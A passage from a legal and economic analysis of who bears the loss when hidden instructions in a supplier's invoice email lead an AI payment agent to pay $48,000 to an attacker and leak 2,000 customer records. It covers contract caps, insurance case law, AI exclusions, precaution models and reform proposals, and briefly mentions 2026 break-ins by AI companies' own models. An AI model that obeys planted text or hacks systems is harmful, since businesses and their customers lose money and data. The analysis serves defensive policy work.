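Businesses often negotiate a higher cap for security failures and keep the ordinary cap for everything else. Suppose the wholesaler obtains a separate cap of $60,000, five times its annual fees. If the provider is fully liable, the wholesaler can now recover the whole $48,000, leaving $12,000 of the cap for the investigation and its customers' claims. If a jury puts only 40% of the fault on the provider, the wholesaler gets $19,200, $7,200 more than under the old cap. If the provider broke no duty, the higher cap is worth nothing, so the wholesaler should not give up the provider's security duties to get it.

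The wholesaler can argue that fees are a poor measure of the risk, because its agent costs $1,000 a month whether it may spend $500 or $50,000 at a time. The provider will answer that one successful email can hit many customers at once, and fifty caps of $60,000 add up to $3 million, five times what those customers pay it in a year. A compromise would tie the cap to the agent's payment limit, here $50,000, and charge less to customers who choose a lower limit. Whatever the cap, the clause should state that misdirected payments and the costs of investigations and customer notices count as direct losses.

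#### Indemnities

A higher cap mainly helps with the wholesaler's own losses. The wholesaler would also want an indemnity for claims by the 2,000 customers, under which the provider defends the claims and pays any compensation. The business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic offer this only for intellectual property claims. The wholesaler would argue that it cannot inspect the model or the harness, and that its customers are suing over a failure in both. The provider would argue that it did not choose to give the agent 2,000 records and an email account, and that it cannot price a promise to cover whatever a customer connects.

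The provider and the wholesaler could divide the claims according to who controlled the cause. The provider would cover claims caused by the failure of a safeguard it had promised, and the wholesaler would cover claims caused by its switching off a safeguard or giving the agent access outside the agreed list. Most claims would probably involve both kinds of cause, so the clause should let an arbitrator split the cost. The provider will also want a limit on its indemnity, because the cap in many standard forms does not apply to indemnities. The indemnity should exclude the supplier's unpaid invoice, because the wholesaler owed that $48,000 before the attacker sent his email.

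## What insurance pays

The provider's liability is capped at $12,000, so the wholesaler has to seek most of the stolen payment from its own insurers. Businesses usually buy several policies, each for a different kind of loss. Whether any of them pays can depend on a few words that insurers wrote before anyone used AI agents.

### Which policy covers which loss

A crime policy covers money stolen from the insured business, so the wholesaler would claim the $48,000 under that policy. A cyber policy mainly covers the costs of a data breach, such as investigators, notices to customers and legal claims, so it would be the first policy to check for the 2,000 leaked records. The provider would turn to technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers a technology company's liability when its product fails and costs a customer money.

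The law firm Fenwick says that cyber and technology policies traditionally covered AI risks without mentioning them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) says that cyber or property insurance may cover lost income when an AI failure disrupts a supply chain.

Commercial general liability insurance covers other people's claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. The stolen $48,000 is none of these. The policy would be more likely to apply if planted text made an agent turn off a tenant's heating and the pipes burst.

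### Computer fraud and social engineering

Crime policies often insure "computer fraud" and "social engineering fraud" separately. A common computer fraud clause covers losses "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer" of money. Social engineering cover applies when a criminal tricks a business into sending the money itself. Insurers usually sell it as an endorsement, an addition to the main policy. Mondaq's *Apache Corporation* notes that such endorsements were widespread by 2016.

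Whether a loss counts as computer fraud or social engineering affects how much the insurer pays. Medidata, a software firm whose case is described below, had a $5 million limit for computer fraud, according to United Policyholders, a consumer group. Social engineering limits are often a small fraction of that.

A business might not be insured for a loss caused by a manipulated agent, even if its policy covers both computer fraud and social engineering. Many social engineering clauses require that an employee relied on the criminal's message, and in the invoice case no employee read the hidden text. An insurer could therefore argue that the attack wasn't social engineering because the criminal tricked only software, and that it was too much like ordinary trickery to be computer fraud. A business that uses agents should ask for wording that covers instructions its software relies on as well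 as those its staff rely on.

### Payments through authorized channels

Courts have disagreed about whether a payment counts as computer fraud when a person authorized to make it was tricked into doing so.

In *Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2016), a contractor authorized to withdraw money from Pestmaster's bank account to pay the company's payroll taxes kept the money instead. The Ninth Circuit read "fraudulently cause a transfer" to require an unauthorized transfer, so the policy did not cover the withdrawals Pestmaster had authorized. The court reasoned that a broader reading would turn a crime policy into a general fraud policy, because almost every business transaction involves a computer. It sent a dispute over $11,991.89 in allegedly unauthorized transfers back to the trial court.

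In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (Fifth Circuit, 2016), a caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details. Apache asked for the request on letterhead, and the criminals emailed a forged letter. An employee called the number on the letter to verify the request, but the number was also fake. Apache then sent the criminals about $7 million, recovered much of it, and claimed a loss of about $2.4 million before its $1 million deductible. The court held that the email was "merely incidental" to an authorized transfer. It reasoned that Apache paid because it owed money on genuine invoices, and sent the money to the wrong account because it had checked the new details badly.

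Two courts instead ruled for policyholders in July 2018. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit upheld a judgment of $5,841,787.37, including interest, for a firm whose staff had wired money after receiving emails that seemed to come from a senior colleague. Medidata's policy covered fraudulent entry of data into a computer system and fraudulent changes to data. The criminals had not hacked in, but their code made the email system display a false sender. The court found that this counted as both, and that the employees' own actions did not break the causal link between the emails and the loss.

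A week later, the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), a dispute over $834,107.76 that the manufacturer had paid to someone posing as a supplier. The company's policy defined computer fraud in nearly the same words as Apache's, but the court ruled that those words did not require hacking. It reasoned that the insurer could have written that limit into the policy if it had wanted one.

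The outcomes do not match how careful the companies were. Apache lost even though it phoned to check the new account, albeit on the wrong number, while American Tooling won despite having no process for checking. The difference is partly legal, since the courts applied different states' laws and only *American Tooling* was published as a full precedent. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit's Crime Policy Covers 'Spoofed' Wire Transfer* (2018) called *Medidata* an "aberration" because of the policy's unusual wording.

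The Ninth Circuit has since moved towards the Sixth Circuit's position. In *Ernst and Haas Management Company, Inc. v. Hiscox, Inc.* (2022), a clerk had wired $200,000 on emailed orders from someone posing as her boss. The court limited *Pestmaster* to embezzlement by someone the insured had trusted with the money. It rejected the argument that a fraudulent payment becomes authorized once the fraud has succeeded, because that reasoning is circular.

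### Hidden text that deceives only software

Two other decisions are closer to the invoice case because automated systems accepted the fraud. In the Eleventh Circuit's *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co* (2018), callers exploited a flaw in an automated phone system to load the same prepaid vouchers onto debit cards repeatedly. The court held that manipulating the system counted as "use" of a computer, but it refused cover for the $10.7 million in dispute because the loss did not follow "directly" from that use. Interactive Communications controlled its money until a bank paid the shops for the cardholders' purchases.

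In *Universal Am. Corp. v Nat'l Union Fire Ins. Co. of Pittsburgh, PA* (New York Court of Appeals, 2015), a health insurer's software had automatically paid more than $18 million for medical services nobody had provided. The insurer's own policy covered a "fraudulent entry" of data, which the court took to mean unauthorized access, such as hacking. The policy therefore did not cover false content from people who were allowed to submit claims.

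None of these courts has ruled on planted instructions, but their reasoning gives some idea of how they would treat the wholesaler's claim.

The Sixth Circuit would probably find the invoice loss covered. It held that the emails directly caused American Tooling's loss even though the company's staff had checked the supplier's progress, chosen which invoices to pay, typed in the account number and had a second person approve the transfer. In the invoice case, the agent read the email and paid with no human involved. The Eleventh Circuit should also find the loss direct, because the $48,000 went straight from the wholesaler's account to the attacker.

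The wholesaler might even have a stronger claim than a business whose clerk was deceived. American Tooling's policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person having the authority" to use the company's computers. The Sixth Circuit relied on a narrow definition of data to find that the exclusion did not apply, but the Ninth Circuit applied it the same year in *Aqua Star*. Mealey's (2018) reports that the seafood company in that case lost because an authorized employee had made the transfers. An AI agent is not a natural person, so an insurer could not easily apply the exclusion to it.

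In the Ninth Circuit, the insurer would compare the agent to Pestmaster's contractor, because the wholesaler had given the agent standing permission to pay up to $50,000. The comparison is weak because the wholesaler, unlike Pestmaster, had never allowed the person who took the money to receive any. *Ernst and Haas* therefore seems the better guide, and it favours cover.

The Ninth Circuit also found cover there under a separate clause on funds transfer fraud, but that clause fits the invoice case less well. It applied to false instructions that seemed to come from an employee, but the invoice attacker posed as a supplier. It also covered instructions that seemed to come from the insured but that "someone else" had fraudulently sent. The wholesaler could argue that the attacker sent the payment order through the wholesaler's agent, but the insurer would answer that the wholesaler's own software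 sent it.

New York law is harder to predict. The insurer would rely on *Universal*, describing the email as false content sent to a mailbox that anyone may write to. The wholesaler would reply that the attacker caused a false account number to appear in its supplier database, which he had no right to use. The facts of *Medidata Solutions, Inc. v. Federal Insurance Co.*, decided by the Southern District of New York in 2017, support the wholesaler. According to the court, Google's email software matched each incoming address to a list of employees and added the matching colleague's name and picture, so the criminals had to fool the software before they could fool Medidata's staff. Under policy wording like Medidata's, the wholesaler has a good case.

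The wholesaler would find it hardest to recover in the Fifth Circuit. It owed its supplier $48,000, so an insurer could again argue that the debt, rather than the email, caused the payment. The wholesaler's best reply is that the computer was more than incidental to the fraud. The criminals who defrauded Apache could have made much the same request by post, but an instruction hidden from people works only on a machine. The Fifth Circuit also stressed Apache's failed phone check and its supervisor's approval, and the agent's payment involved neither. These differences matter, but the court might still reject the claim because it was so worried about turning computer fraud cover into general fraud cover.

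### The AI exclusions of 2026

Even a good claim under these cases could fail if the policy has an AI exclusion. In January 2026, Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI.
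- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under separate cover for products and completed work.

The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. The model inside the wholesaler's agent qualifies. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one of several causes. None of the three forms affects the $48,000, because general liability insurance did not cover it anyway, but they could remove cover for the burst pipes.

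The insurer Berkley has a much broader exclusion for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, quotes it as covering "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". A provider with this exclusion in its errors and omissions policy would have almost no insurance for its main product, and might be unable to pay the wholesaler even a capped claim. "Any person" could also include an attacker who used AI to write his email.

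It is unclear how many policies now contain such exclusions. Insurers file forms with state regulators, but they often use a form for only some customers, or never use it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports on data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks these filings. Seven insurers accounted for more than 60% of the AI exclusions filed early in the year. About 40% were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a main policy reaches its limit. Some insurers wrote their own definitions, which name autonomous agents.

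The co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance and so stood to gain, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's exclusions immediately. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but thought some insurers would charge more for AI risks rather than exclude them. She knew of no leading case on how courts will read the exclusions.

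### Policies written for AI, and their conditions

Testudo's own policy is one of several new products meant to fill the gap. According to Big “I”, it covers claims that other people bring against a business for financial loss caused by negligent errors in AI output, and for injury, property damage, defamation and infringement of intellectual property. It also covers unintentional disclosure of protected data through AI output. If a court treats the agent's email to the attacker as output, the policy could help with claims over the 2,000 records. It would not replace the $48,000, because that is the wholesaler's own loss.

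The provider could not buy the policy, because Testudo does not insure companies that develop AI, sell it as a service or adapt a model to build a particular application. Testudo reasons that technology errors and omissions insurance already covers them. That insurance is of little use to a provider whose policy has an exclusion like Berkley's.

Insurers set different security conditions. Testudo promises not to conduct intrusive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy, but it learns less about how customers have set up their agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links its insurance for agents to its own security standard, AIUC-1, which involves an outside audit and repeated tests with hostile inputs. Insuraviews' presenters expect some ordinary insurers to exclude AI completely and others to cover AI use that the customer has disclosed and can open to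 audit.

Ordinary crime and cyber insurance can also have strict conditions. Insurers often ask applicants whether they phone suppliers to confirm new bank details, and some policies cover social engineering losses only if the business made that call. A wholesaler could lose its cover if it answered yes when a bookkeeper made the calls, then gave the job to an agent that does not make them. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. The company agreed to the cancellation within weeks.

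### The invoice case under two invented policies

The two policies below are invented. The first is a crime policy with a $500,000 limit for computer fraud, a $25,000 limit for social engineering, and a $5,000 deductible that is subtracted from the loss before either limit applies.

| How the insurer or court classifies the theft | Insurer pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|
| Computer fraud | $43,000 | $5,000 |
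| Social engineering | $25,000 | $23,000 |
| Neither, because no employee was deceived | $0 | $48,000 |

The insurer might argue that the wholesaler lost nothing when the agent paid the attacker, because it already owed that sum to its supplier, and that the loss came only when it paid the real supplier. Travelers made this argument against American Tooling, and the Sixth Circuit rejected it. The court compared it to saying that a woman about to repay a debt with a five-dollar bill loses nothing if someone snatches the bill. But the wholesaler cannot also claim for the payment to the real supplier, because that payment settles a genuine debt.

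An insurer that pays usually takes over its customer's claim against whoever caused the loss, but the provider's $12,000 cap would apply to the insurer too. If the insurer paid only $25,000, many states would let the wholesaler recover its uninsured $23,000 first, so the whole $12,000 might go to the wholesaler.

The second policy would probably pay nothing, because it excludes "any loss arising out of the use of artificial intelligence by any person". Its other terms look more generous. They cover up to $500,000 for any fraud, whether the criminal deceives a person or a computer, and up to $500,000 for the costs of a data breach, with one $5,000 deductible for the whole incident. If the wholesaler also spent $15,000 on investigators and notices to customers, its total loss would be $63,000, and it would receive $58,000 without the exclusion.

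The insurer has the better argument under the exclusion unless the policy makes an exception for agents that the wholesaler disclosed when it applied. An AI agent made the payment and sent out the records, and "arising out of" usually requires only a loose connection. The wholesaler could respond that the loss arose from a forged invoice, which might have fooled a clerk too, and that courts read exclusions narrowly. It could strengthen this argument by showing that the agent still pays the invoice when the hidden text is removed.

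## Whether these rules encourage safer agents

The wholesaler will probably bear much of the $48,000 loss in the invoice case, because the provider's liability is capped and the insurance claim is uncertain. That could still be sensible if it leads similar firms to check new bank details in future. Economists judge liability rules largely by the precautions they lead people to take before anything goes wrong.

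### The least-cost avoider

Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, credits the American law professor Guido Calabresi with the first analytical work on how liability changes behaviour. In the simplest form of this analysis, the aim is to minimise the total of spending on precautions and expected accident losses. As under Hand's formula, a precaution is wasteful if it costs more than the losses it prevents, so the best outcome usually includes some accidents.

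The least-cost avoider is the party who could have prevented an accident most cheaply. In Shavell's example, an injurer can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and the victim can prevent it by spending 20. Only the injurer should act, so the law should make the injurer pay for the loss.

Shavell warns that this idea can mislead because it assumes that either party could remove the risk. In most accidents, each party can only reduce the risk, and some care from both is best. Cases of manipulated agents are closer to these accidents. A provider can make its agent less likely to follow planted text, and a deployer can phone a supplier before paying a new account, but neither precaution will stop every attack.

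The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If courts set due care at the level that minimises total costs, both rules lead an injurer to take that much care, though they differ in other ways.

Under negligence, a court has to know what each precaution costs and how well it works, and the rule affects only precautions that a court can observe. Shavell's example of one it can't observe is how often a driver looks in the mirror. For a provider, an example might be how hard its engineers looked for new attacks before a release. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the loss, and the provider has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those no court would notice.

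The rules also affect how much of a risky activity takes place. Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that a careful driver who pays only for negligence has no reason to count the accidents that careful driving still causes, and so drives too much. A careful deployer would likewise ignore the remaining risk to outsiders when deciding how many tasks to give its agent. Strict liability corrects this, but victims who expect full compensation then have no financial reason to protect themselves. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to careless victims. Someone must still bear the "residual" loss that occurs when everybody has been careful. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) reconsiders the cheapest cost avoider in light of that loss.

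All of these results assume that the liable party can pay. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a small company may be no more deterred by a very large judgment than by a moderate one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The attacker is the extreme case, since he is liable for everything but will probably never pay.

### A model of the $48,000 payment

Suppose a provider has many customers like the wholesaler, and each could lose $48,000 to a planted instruction. The figures below are invented and are per customer per year. Confirming every change of bank details by phone costs the deployer $500 here, because the average customer has more changes to check than the wholesaler did in the earlier negligence example. The provider can add a defence against planted text for $400.

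| Precaution | Chance of loss | Cost of precaution | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $0 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Deployer confirms changes | 1% | $500 | $480 | $980 |
| Provider adds a defence | 2% | $400 | $960 | $1,360 |
| Both | 0.5% | $900 | $240 | $1,140 |

The total cost is lowest when only the deployer acts. The provider's defence costs less than the phone calls, but it also prevents fewer losses. Once the deployer is making the calls, the defence would prevent only another $240 of expected losses, less than the $400 it costs.

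#### With a $12,000 cap

Suppose the provider pays $12,000 of each loss and the deployer bears the other $36,000. If nobody is taking precautions, the provider's defence would lower the chance of a loss by three percentage points, which saves the provider 3% of $12,000, or $360. The defence costs $400, so the provider doesn't adopt it. If the deployer is already making the calls, the defence would save the provider only $60.

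For the deployer, however, confirming changes costs $500 and lowers the chance of a loss by four percentage points, which saves it 4% of $36,000, or $1,440. A deployer that knows these figures will make the calls, and total costs fall to $980, the lowest possible. In this model, the cap does no harm when the deployer is well informed, because it leaves most of the loss with the party that can prevent it most cheaply.

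The result is much worse if the deployer does not know the risk. If it thinks the chance of a loss is 0.5% a year, it expects to lose $180 a year and will not spend $500 to avoid that. The provider still does nothing, and total costs stay at $2,400.

The provider might know the true risk, but it could lose sales by telling customers. Shavell observes that firms lack the right incentives to inform customers about the dangers of their products. Competition may not help either. In an example from his 1980 article, diners know how often restaurants in general cause food poisoning, but cannot tell which restaurants are clean. A restaurant therefore cannot charge more for better hygiene, so none spends more on it. A wholesaler that knows agents are vulnerable but cannot tell which provider has spent the $400 is in the diners' position. Published test results help, though their success rates do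 not measure the yearly chance of losing money.

#### With full repayment by the provider

If the provider must repay all $48,000, it will spend the $400 on its defence because doing so saves it $1,440. The deployer, now certain of a refund, stops making calls. Total costs are $1,360, which is $1,040 less than when nobody acts but $380 more than when an informed deployer does. With these numbers, the cap leads to lower total costs on average only if more than about 73% of deployers know the risk.

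A defence of contributory negligence seems to combine the advantages of both rules when deployers understand the risk. If deployers get refunds only when they have confirmed the change, an informed deployer will make the calls and the total returns to $980. But a deployer that thinks the risk is tiny may not make them. It then has no claim, and the provider has no reason to protect it because it owes that customer nothing.

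The provider could solve this problem by building the agent so that it cannot pay a changed account until an employee has confirmed the details, and taking $500 off the price to cover the customer's staff time. With $480 in expected refunds, this would cost the provider $980, compared with $1,360 when it relies on its own defence. Full liability would therefore give the provider a reason to ensure that its customers take the cheaper precaution, including those that know nothing about prompt injection. This works only if employees make the calls and do not just click to say they have.

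A provider with little money would respond less to liability. If one email campaign hits 50 customers and the provider has only $600,000, it can pay each of them at most $12,000 before becoming insolvent, so its defence is worth only $360 per customer to it, as it was under the cap. Kolt therefore suggests allocating liability according to who has the resources to remedy the harm as well as who can prevent it.

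#### Harm to the 2,000 customers

Adding the customer records to the model changes which precautions are worthwhile. Suppose the same attack also leaks the records and causes $20 of harm to each of the 2,000 customers, or $40,000 in total. Phoning a supplier protects only the payment, while the provider's defence protects the records too because it makes the agent less likely to follow the planted text.

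With the calls alone, the chance of a leak remains 5%, which adds $2,000 of expected harm and brings total costs to $2,980. With both precautions, the chance falls to 2% and the total to $1,940. The provider's $400 is now worth spending even when the deployer makes the calls, and this holds whenever the harm from a leak exceeds about $2.67 per customer.

If the law makes neither company pay for this harm, neither will consider it when choosing precautions. The provider still compares $400 with its savings under the cap and does nothing. Better information for deployers would not help, because an informed deployer would take the precaution that protects its own money. The rules on whether customers can claim may therefore affect the design of agents more than the argument over who bears the $48,000.

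#### What a market model adds

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a more general model in which one AI provider serves several competing firms, and only the firms bear the cost of safety failures. The provider has some reason to invest in safety because it can charge more for safer AI, but it may invest too little because its fees do not capture all the benefit to its customers. Competition among the firms generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The results are similar in an extension where the provider is liable for accidents, because it can pass the cost on in its fees.

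That last result suggests moving liability to the provider might change less than either side expects. But Tsoy models errors that become rarer with more training data, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice. An attacker looks for whatever the training missed, so extra data may improve safety less. Tsoy also assumes that the firms understand the value of a safer model, and the invoice case depends largely on whether they do.

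### Evidence from earlier shifts in liability

Companies may not respond to liability as these models predict. Shavell described the empirical research on whether liability reduces accidents as "somewhat limited", and the studies he listed were mostly about cars. Payment fraud and data breaches are closer comparisons for agents, and lawmakers and card networks have several times changed who bears those losses.

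#### British and American bank cards

The security engineer Ross Anderson made the best-known comparison, between American and British banks, in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without the bank's records. Anderson reported that British banks became careless and then suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. He thought the American banks spent their money more effectively.

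The argument applies well to agents that run on a provider's servers, since the provider, like the bank, controls both the system and the records. The evidence is weaker, because Anderson relied on investigations of individual frauds and gave no fraud rates when comparing British and American banking, which also differed in many other ways.

#### The American chip-card deadline

In October 2015, the card networks changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in most American shops. If the bank had issued a chip card and the shop could not read chips, the shop's side now bore the loss. Visa reported that by December 2017, counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded to chip readers was 76% lower than two years earlier.

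This is a before-and-after comparison by a company that had promoted the change, and the merchants that upgraded may have differed from those that did not. Some of the fraud also moved to remote payments, such as online purchases with stolen card numbers. In a 2018 study, the Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

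The chip deadline is a good precedent for a rule that makes a company bear the loss if it lacks a particular control, such as a hold on changed bank details, because anyone can check whether the control was in place. But the deadline is a poor guide to how much fraud such a rule would prevent, since chips are very hard to copy and nobody has a comparable fix for planted instructions. Attackers would probably also move to agents without the control, or go back to deceiving employees.

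#### Reimbursement in the UK

The British reimbursement scheme is the most direct test of making payment firms bear losses from deception. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back 86% of the money they lost in covered cases during the scheme's first three months. The scheme's effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. According to the industry body UK Finance, losses to authorised push payment fraud fell by 2% in 2024, to £450.7 million, but the scheme began only that October. Losses in the first half of 2025 were £257.5 million, 12% more than a year earlier.

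These totals show that refunding victims is not the same as preventing fraud, but they do not prove that the scheme failed, since fraud might have grown faster without it. The scheme also splits the cost of refunds equally between the sending and receiving banks, which gives two parties with different information a reason to act. An agent's provider and deployer could share losses in the same way, though banks can watch for suspicious accounts across millions of payments and a wholesaler cannot.

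#### Breach-notification laws

The study with the strongest design examined laws that did not directly shift losses. American states introduced laws at different times requiring companies to tell people about data breaches. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used these differences in timing to compare identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. After accounting for lasting differences between states and for national trends, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1%.

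The effect is modest, and some of it may have come from people protecting themselves after receiving a notice. The study lends some support to requiring companies to report attacks on agents, so that deployers would know more about the risk. In the invented model, that knowledge is worth up to $1,420 per customer per year, the difference between $2,400 and $980. A real reporting rule would probably achieve much less, because many firms would not read the reports or act on them.

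#### Agents themselves

No published study appears to have measured whether liability has changed how companies deploy AI agents. The technology is recent, and courts have decided very few cases about it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo gives his informed opinion that negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in the related field of computer security.

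The visible responses so far are changes to contracts. AI companies have written terms that make users responsible for what agents do, and some insurers have excluded AI from their policies. One would expect both from companies that take liability seriously, but these changes shift the cost of an attack without making one less likely. Researchers could learn more about whether the rules encourage safer agents by comparing agents' default settings, such as payment limits and approval steps, before and after a change in the law.

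### Proposals for reform

Many proposals for AI liability respond to harms other than the manipulation of agents, especially the break-ins by AI companies' own models in the summer of 2026. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A rule for manipulated agents has to account for an outside attacker and a deployer that chose the agent's permissions.

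#### Strict liability for providers

Supporters of strict liability argue that the provider understands the agent best and can improve it for every customer at once. Strict liability would also spare victims from proving what went wrong inside a model. *Acting with AI* (2026) traces this position to two legal scholars. David Vladeck argued in 2014 that strict liability might be the only stable way to allocate losses from advanced AI, and Morgan focused in 2023 on defects in the system as a whole. The paper favours examining how the person and the AI interacted where records allow it. It accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when evidence is truly unavailable, but adds that missing logs are not neutral if the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Under any liability rule, a court could therefore draw conclusions against a provider that failed to keep records of what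 its agent read.

The main objection to making the provider fully liable is that it does not choose what the agent can reach. A provider that must refund every loss would charge careful customers for the carelessness of others, and customers might grant dangerous permissions because the provider bears the risk. The provider can partly address these problems by charging more for a higher payment limit or by refusing to let an agent pay new accounts unattended. Full liability works well in the model because the provider has these powers over the product. The case for it is therefore strong against a provider that runs the harness but weak against a company that only trained the AI model.

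Strict liability also does little when the provider cannot pay. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making agent providers responsible for actions outside the user's mandate, and suggests requiring high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally makes it easier for insurers to act as private regulators, for instance by setting security conditions. But regulation by insurers mainly concerns harm to third parties, so it would do more for the 2,000 customers than for a wholesaler that loses its own money.

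American courts are unlikely to adopt this rule on their own. Calo told Axios that courts probably would not impose strict liability on AI makers if they saw AI as socially useful. Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts generally impose strict liability only when an activity is both dangerous and uncommon. He regards the second requirement as a mistake. AI agents become less likely to meet it as more businesses use them.

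#### A duty of care with a safe harbour

A legislature could instead keep negligence but list precautions that count as reasonable care, giving companies that take them a safe harbour from liability. The list might include a hold on changed bank details, limits on where the agent can send files, and logs of everything it reads. Companies would know in advance which precautions are enough, and a court could check each one without estimating how often attacks succeed.

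Shavell's point about precautions that courts cannot see applies strongly to any such list. A provider inside the safe harbour has no legal reason to do more, even if it discovers a cheap new defence. Lists also become outdated quickly when models and attacks change within months. A legislature could have a technical body revise the list, and could treat compliance as strong evidence of care that a claimant can still rebut. Both changes would reduce the certainty that was the safe harbour's main attraction.

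Without a list, juries have to decide what was careless, and may do so in unexpected ways. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases about generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping and a loss of data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again. Depending on the method of counting, some of the AI's share moved to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI.

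This could matter in the invoice case because the wholesaler was both the user and a victim. In states that bar claimants who were mostly at fault, a small shift of blame toward the wholesaler could leave it with nothing instead of a partial recovery. However, the participants judged short written scenarios without hearing evidence or deliberating with others, and blaming a user is sometimes correct. Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for all of the victim's recoverable loss. That would help the 2,000 customers, who could collect the full amount from either company and leave the two companies to dispute their shares.

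#### Deployer responsibility

Leaving losses with deployers is close to the current rule for stolen payments. Supporters can argue that deployers control the agent's permissions and payment limits, and this argument holds in the model as long as the deployer understands the risk. The rule also discourages businesses from using agents for tasks where the savings are too small to justify the risk.

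Critics reply that this rule gives the provider little reason to improve the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's framework and warns that a party that bears none of the losses will invest too little in preventing them. Its example is a human supervisor who is held responsible for approving the final step, while whoever designed the faulty memory that led to it is not.

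*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a related objection about deployers. A deployer that checks its agent carefully pays the whole cost, although others can use the tools and knowledge this produces. If it also bears only a fraction of the harm its agent causes, it will check too little, or in the extreme case not at all. The paper presents strict liability, compulsory insurance and required audit trails as ways to make deployers account for the full cost. Its argument is strongest for leaked records, where outsiders suffer much of the harm, whereas a wholesaler that stands to lose $36,000 of its own money already has a good reason to protect its payments.

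#### Leaving it to contract

Businesses could also decide for themselves who bears the loss. The best theoretical support for this position comes from Shavell's 1980 article, which argues that when customers know the risks perfectly, the liability rule does not matter because the market rewards safer sellers anyway. He also thinks commercial customers tend to know more than consumers because they buy often and in large quantities. A large retailer that tests several agents and negotiates a higher cap for security failures fits this description fairly well.

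Better disclosure would help the wholesaler, which buys on standard terms, compare providers, but it would not help the wholesaler's customers. The wholesaler and its provider can agree on a price and a liability cap that suit them both because neither expects to pay for the harm when customers' records leak.

Contracts between experienced businesses therefore seem adequate for dealing with stolen payments. For smaller deployers, the better rule would make the provider liable if it ships an agent that can pay a changed account without confirmation, and the deployer liable if it knowingly turns that safeguard off. This rule is closer to the chip-card deadline than to general strict liability. Harm to outsiders needs a separate rule, because neither the provider nor the deployer has much reason to prevent losses that fall on other people.

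### What the AI AGENT Act would change

The main federal bill on consumer agents addresses few of these questions. Senator Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act*, which he introduced on July 21, 2026, as S. 5051, is mainly a competition measure that would require large online platforms to admit agents their users have authorized. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the AI LEAD Act deal with liability separately.

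The bill builds on a discussion draft from June, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026). Under the draft, an agent must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user, and keep records the user can see. No contract or user consent can waive these duties. An agent that paid a thief because of a hidden sentence in an email would seem to breach several of them.

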